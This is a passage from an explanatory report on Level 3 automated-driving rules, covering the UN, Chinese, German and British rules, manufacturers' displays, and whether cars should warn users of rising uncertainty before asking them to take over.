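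An approved car must therefore already estimate its sensor range, which is one important part of its ability to handle the situation, and act on the result. It does not have to show the user this estimate, although a carmaker could do so fairly easily with a message such as "slower because of spray". Sensor range covers only some of the ways a system can be uncertain. For example, a classifier can still be wrong about an object 40 metres away in clear air.

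### Checks on the user

The regulation requires the car to collect much more information about the user than it has to give her. If she leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes her belt, the system must request a takeover. It must also check that she is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the driver's controls. If it has not confirmed two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn her, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover.

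With the longest permitted intervals, a user who falls asleep might not get the warning for 30 seconds, or the request for another 15. Ten more seconds could then pass before the minimal risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car would cover about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A camera that recognises closed eyes could shorten this delay considerably.

Availability in this sense is close to SAE's receptivity. A user who blinks and shifts in her seat while watching a film passes the availability check, even if she does not know that a lorry is beside her.

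The regulation has a stricter test for takeover. If the user responds to a request by grasping the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that she is "attentive". It can count her as attentive if it detects that she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking in the mirrors, or has her head turned towards the driving task. This is a sensible safeguard against people who grab the wheel while still looking at a screen. But it tests only where she is looking, and drivers in the Leeds experiment were soon scanning the road without necessarily knowing what to look for.

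### The new UN regulation on automated driving systems

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two regulations for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is meant to let countries recognise each other's approvals, as Regulation 157 does.

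Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

The new rules separate features that need a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from those that do not, called ADSF-2. A Level 3 motorway feature is an ADSF-1 feature. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a list of late corrections, shows that the draft also includes a criterion based on whether someone is looking at the area relevant to driving.

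The international motoring federation, FIA, reports in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that users must also get clear guidance on how the system works and on its limits. It adds that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

None of these accounts mentions a duty to signal rising uncertainty. Such a duty could still exist, since the accounts are only summaries, but they would probably have mentioned a requirement this new. The regulation's approach also makes a detailed display rule less likely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on a carmaker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A carmaker could include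 an uncertainty signal in that argument and would then have to show that the signal works.

Experts are still writing guidance on how to interpret the rules. One British proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an ADSF-1 system hand over to the user when someone such as a police officer gives it instructions. The system could rarely predict such a takeover, and an uncertainty signal would help little. A second proposal, from SAE (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026), would clarify that, after leaving the operational design domain, features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop somewhere safe.

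There may be another chance to add a signal. According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), governments including China, Japan, Britain, the United States and the EU proposed at least two rounds of amendments in November 2026, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

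*China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, written by SESEC for European companies, reports that Level 3 systems in China must monitor whether the driver is ready to resume control and must clearly signal when they switch on and off. Carmakers must also explain the system's limits and the user's responsibilities in the owner's manual and through dashboards, websites and other channels. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, a Chinese press report by 蔺 (2026), also covers the monitoring requirement and adds that the explanation should include how the user's role changes. Neither source describes a signal that changes with the system's confidence.

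In Matsuo and colleagues' experiment, reading a manual was not enough, which suggests that how drivers receive an explanation matters. An explanation on the dashboard after a real takeover would be closer to what helped in that study than a web page would. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, also covered in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, would go further by requiring carmakers to train owners and supply instruction videos.

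The standard's voluntary 2024 predecessor has a clause that comes close to early notice. According to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), the system must use "reasonable control strategies" both when its operating conditions are about to lapse and when they have lapsed. This requires the car to respond in advance but not to inform the user in advance, so a car that quietly slowed down would seem to satisfy it.

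China also requires more of the car when the user fails to respond. A Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Regulation 157 permits such lane changes but also allows approval of cars that can only stop in their lane. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the Chinese rule raises *b*, the value of the car's own fallback, at least where the road has a shoulder.

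### The user's duties in Germany and Britain

Traffic law sets the user's duties, separately from the rules for approving cars. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let users of Level 3 systems turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer apply. The system must announce the need to take over perceptibly and early enough to leave the user sufficient time, but the Act does not require any earlier signal.

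Under the "obvious circumstances" rule, an uncertainty signal could widen the user's legal duty, even though the carmaker meant it only as help. If the status light stays constant while the commuter watches her film, she can argue that nothing obvious happened. But if an amber light had been on for six minutes, a court might expect her to have looked up and noticed the spray.

British law differs from the German rule. In a joint report before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission examined that rule and SAE's example of a burst tyre. They concluded that a "user-in-charge", their term for the person in the driver's seat, need not monitor the road or respond to events without a takeover request. They wanted the request to be clear, to engage more than one sense, and to leave the user enough time to gain situation awareness.

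The Act largely follows this plan. The user is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on. A request to take over starts a transition period in which she must do so. An approved car must give her enough time to prepare and must handle the situation safely if she doesn't respond. The Act doesn't require any signal before the request, though ministers can set more detailed requirements in regulations. Britain aims to have the full approval scheme in operation in the second half of 2027.

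British law thus relies on the length of the transition period, rather than on an uncertainty signal, to give users time to prepare. This is fine if the car can keep driving safely throughout the period. A ten-second period leaves a slow user no spare time, by Hua and colleagues' estimate of how long users need to prepare.

The California DMV (2025) has proposed a definition of the fallback-ready user that closely follows SAE's. It requires the user to be receptive to evident failures, so a user in California would have to notice a burst tyre, whereas British law lets the user rely on the car to detect it.

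| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Information before a takeover request | Early or graded uncertainty signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Constant status signal | Not required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft | Guidance on use and limits | None in published summaries |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Applies from July 2027 | Status signals, explanation of limits | None in published summaries |
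| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Carmaker's description of the system | Not required |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly in force | Left to detailed regulations | Not required by the Act |

### What Mercedes and BMW showed their users

Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot in 2021 for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW brought Personal Pilot to its 7 Series in 2024, also for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Both systems needed approval under Regulation 157, so their users got the constant status signal and the escalating request that the regulation requires.

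In Mercedes's Drive Pilot, lights in the steering-wheel rim were white when the system was available, turquoise when it was driving and red when the user had to take over. The colours did not show the system's confidence, so the lights were the same turquoise on an easy stretch of road as they were a second before a takeover request. Neither Mercedes nor BMW is known to have added a display of how close its system was to its limits.

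An early signal was less necessary than in the commuter's car, because both companies kept their operational design domains narrow. Drive Pilot did not operate in heavy rain, for example, and Mercedes fitted a sensor to detect wet roads. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, compared with 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s², it stops in 35 metres rather than 163. Cars offering Level 3 at 130 km/h in mixed weather would face many more of the gradual, doubtful situations in which an early signal could help.

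### Level 3 at the end of 2026

Mercedes and BMW, the two German pioneers, will not offer such a car soon because they have dropped Level 3 for the time being. The trade magazine Autohaus reported this in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* in November 2026, adding that driver assistance is taking on more tasks and robotaxis are spreading.

In China, by contrast, the government gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025, and road tests are continuing. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, told 蔺 that Level 3 would reach large scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Ji is close to the industry and made the forecast just after the new standard appeared, and two conditionally approved models are a small base for it. If the forecast is right, however, Chinese carmakers will make most of the practical decisions about what fallback-ready users see.

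General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" motorway driving from 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. It plans to use turquoise lights on the dashboard and outside mirrors to show when the system is driving. These lights are again a status signal, although the company has time to add other signals before the car goes on sale.

### Records from real Level 3 use

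No published crash or takeover records from ordinary Level 3 driving show whether users who know about rising uncertainty take over more safely. BMW's failure data come from test drives with professional drivers, and the takeovers in *BATON* come from Level 2 cars. Records from Drive Pilot or Personal Pilot could not answer the question on their own either, because neither system had a version with an uncertainty signal for comparison.

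Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs every takeover request, the reason for it, how the user switched the system off, and any minimal risk manoeuvre or detected collision. Researchers could use these entries to count how often unplanned requests occur and how often nobody responds. However, the timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to measure a gain in reaction time like the 0.27 seconds in the heartbeat study. The regulation also does not require the recorder to log the system's confidence before the request or where the user was looking.

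Even with good recorders, comparing cars with and without an uncertainty signal would require a large fleet. Suppose users fail to respond to 1 per cent of takeover requests without the signal and 0.5 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 4,700 requests in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At one request every ten hours, that is 47,000 hours of automated driving per group. A few thousand cars could reach this total within months. The lack of cars with a signal and of public access to the logs is a bigger obstacle than the amount of driving.

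Regulation 157 leaves access to recorded data to national law, but access may improve. China has required data recorders for automated driving since January 2026, and its Supreme People's Court said in September 2026 that courts may order carmakers to hand over the records when the cause of a crash is in dispute. Monitoring of cars in use under UN Regulation 185 could eventually provide broader figures, if regulators publish them.
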